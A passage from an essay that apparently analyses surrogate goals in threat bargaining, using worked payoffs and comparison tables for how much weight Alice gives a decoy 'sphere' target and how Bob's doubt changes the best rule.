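Yudkowsky considered and rejected a decoy that ranked below every other outcome. If Alice cares that much about the sphere, she pays even when Bob is probably bluffing. For example, if she never puts the chance of execution below 1%, any weight above 4,000 makes her concede every time. Bob then expects 40 from a sphere threat, and Alice loses 40.

This is still better for her than losing 58, if the number of threats stays the same. But suppose someone would have to spend 30 preparing a threat, perhaps to find out where Alice lives and make himself credible. A death threat would bring him 25 on average, so he used to leave her alone. A sphere threat now brings him 40, a profit of 10, so he threatens her. Against this person, Alice's result falls from 0 to −40.

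Whether dominant weight helps her overall depends on how many such people there are. Without a surrogate, she loses 5,800 from 100 threats. If she loses 40 per threat instead, 145 threats add up to the same loss, so the surrogate helps only if the number of threats rises by less than 45%. With a slightly cheaper sphere, she loses 28 per threat, and the number of threats could double without leaving her worse off than she was without a surrogate.

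It is easy to imagine the number of threats rising by more than 45%. Suppose 1,000 people could threaten Alice, and their preparation costs are spread evenly between 0 and 50. Without a surrogate, threats are worthwhile for the 500 people whose costs are below 25, and she loses 29,000 in total. With dominant weight, they are worthwhile for 800 people, and she loses 32,000. With a sphere that costs 9 to make, they are worthwhile for 506, and she loses about 14,200. If only 100 people had costs between 25 and 40, in addition to the 500 with costs below 25, dominant weight would instead reduce her loss to 24,000.

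### What Alice spends on guarding the surrogate

These figures leave out anything Alice spends to stop people from making spheres, a kind of waste that Baumann warned about in 2018. The more weight she gives the surrogate, the more she is willing to spend.

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a jeweller will happen to make a sphere of the forbidden size. If Alice counts the sphere as a loss of 100, she will accept a loss of at most 0.1 to prevent it. If she counts it as a loss of 18,000, she will accept a loss of up to 18. If she faces one threat over the same period, losing 18 would cancel the entire benefit of a dominant surrogate, which reduces her loss from 58 to 40.

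Even equal weight can lead her to spend too much on preventing threats. She loses 58 on average from a sphere threat by her new preferences, because she now minds executed sphere threats as much as she used to mind executed death threats. By her original goal, she loses only 28. If she spends 50 to keep Bob away from platinum, she thinks she has saved 8, but her designers would say she has wasted 22. At worst, she spends 58 and the surrogate achieves nothing.

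A dormant surrogate would avoid only the spending on jewellers, while a policy of responding as if she minded the sphere would avoid both kinds of waste.

### The rules side by side

Bob fully believes Alice in every column except the one about disbelief. In that column, he thinks she will ignore sphere threats, so he threatens her life. The sphere reduces his payoff by 10 unless the table shows a different number.

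| Rule | Bob's choice | Alice's result | Alice's result if Bob disbelieves her | Number of threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little weight: concedes to 50% of sphere threats | Her life, for 25 | −58 | −58 | Unchanged |
| Equal weight | Either target, for 25 | Between −58 and −28 | −58 | Unchanged |
| Slightly more: the sphere costs Bob 9 | The sphere, for 25.3 | −28 | −58 | Very slightly higher |
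| Equal weight, but concedes to only 65% of death threats | The sphere, for 25 | −28 | −61 | Unchanged, or lower if Bob disbelieves her |
| Dominant weight: always concedes to sphere threats | The sphere, for 40 | −40, plus any spending on guarding the sphere | −58 | Higher, possibly by a lot |

On these assumptions, slightly more weight is the best choice. It matches the best result in the table when Bob believes Alice, does no harm when he doesn't, and attracts hardly any new threats. But its advantage depends heavily on Bob being almost certain that Alice is telling the truth.

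### When Bob is only partly convinced

Suppose Bob thinks there is a probability *d* that Alice is pretending and will refuse every sphere threat. With a sphere that costs him 9, his expected gain falls from 25.3 to 25.3 − 34.3*d*. He goes back to death threats once *d* exceeds about 0.9%.

Under the other rules, Bob can have more doubt and still prefer to threaten the sphere. If Alice concedes to only 65% of death threats, he prefers it until *d* exceeds about 7%. With dominant weight, he prefers it until *d* reaches 30%. The next table shows what a genuine Alice loses at different levels of doubt, and includes a moderate rule under which she concedes to 80% of sphere threats.

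| Rule | 0.5% doubt | 5% doubt | 10% doubt | 40% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly more: the sphere costs Bob 9 | 28 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Concedes to only 65% of death threats | 28 | 28 | 61 | 61 |
| Concedes to 80% of sphere threats | 32 | 32 | 32 | 58 |
| Always concedes to sphere threats | 40 | 40 | 40 | 58 |

At 5% doubt, conceding less to death threats gives the best result, but only if Bob believes that Alice has become tougher. Any target would like to seem tougher, so he may think she is bluffing. If he thinks she still concedes to 70% of death threats, he will threaten her life and she will lose 61.

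The formula for Bob's expected gain also gives the smallest increase in weight that would make up for his doubts. He collects 40 only if Alice is genuine and concedes, which happens with probability *q*(1 − *d*). He prefers the sphere if 50*q*(1 − *d*) − 10 is more than 25, so *q* must exceed 0.7/(1 − *d*). Alice then loses slightly more than 28/(1 − *d*). At 10% doubt, she has to concede to about 78% of sphere threats and loses 31; at 20%, the figures are 87.5% and 35. She therefore needs dominant weight only when Bob's doubt is close to 30%. Above that, no concession rate is enough if he still loses 10 when a sphere threat fails and the demand stays at 40.

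Extra weight chosen in this way attracts almost no additional threats, because Bob's doubts cancel out the extra leverage. But if Alice sets *q* at 0.875 and threateners later become certain that she is genuine, a sphere threat will be worth 33.75 to them instead of about 25, and more people will find it worthwhile to threaten her. She should therefore reduce the weight as she becomes easier to believe, but an agent that has committed to keeping its surrogate goal unchanged may not be able to.

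### Other assumptions that change the ranking

Alice may misjudge Bob's costs. If she thinks the sphere costs him 9 but it costs 12, he expects only 24.4 from threatening to make it, so he makes a death threat instead and she is back to losing 58. The 2019 models of private information show why this risk favours giving the sphere extra weight. In this example, Alice gives up fairly little for the protection. If she concedes to slightly more than 75% of sphere threats, even someone who would have to spend 20 on the sphere will prefer that threat to a death threat, and she loses about 30.

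Conceding less to death threats can also look better than the first table suggests if we account for the number of threats. Suppose none of the 1,000 potential threateners believes in the surrogate. If Alice concedes to only 65% of death threats, 450 people threaten her instead of 500, and her total loss falls from 29,000 to 27,450. But the number of executed threats against her life rises from 150 to about 158. Someone who cares mainly about preventing those would still count this as a failure.

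The comparison also assumes that Bob always demands 40. This is reasonable when Alice responds to both threats alike, but if she always concedes, he has a reason to ask for more. If he demands 58 and she pays, she is no better off than she was without a surrogate, and any higher demand leaves her worse off.

The ranking also depends on how much harm an executed death threat would do, as in Baumann's 2019 model. Take the first section's more extreme case, where the harm is 10,000 and Alice is so frightened that she refuses only one death threat in a hundred. She expects to lose 139.6 without a surrogate, 39.6 if Bob switches to a sphere threat and she concedes at the same rate, and 40 if she always concedes. Her expected loss per threat is only 0.4 higher with dominant weight than with equal weight, because she was already conceding almost every time. The number of threats could more than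 triple before she was worse off than without a surrogate.

Conceding less often to death threats becomes far more dangerous. If Alice lowers her concession rate from 99% to 94% and Bob ignores the surrogate, her expected loss rises from 139.6 to 637.6.

Extra weight also becomes a poor way to offset Bob's doubts. He already expects 39.5 from a death threat, so raising his chance of success with the sphere to 100% gives him only 0.5 more. He will go back to threatening Alice's life if he sees more than a 1% chance that she is pretending. She could offer him more by paying a larger demand when he threatens the sphere. If he asked for 60 and she always paid, he would prefer to threaten the sphere until his doubt reached about 29%, and she would lose 60 instead of 139.6.
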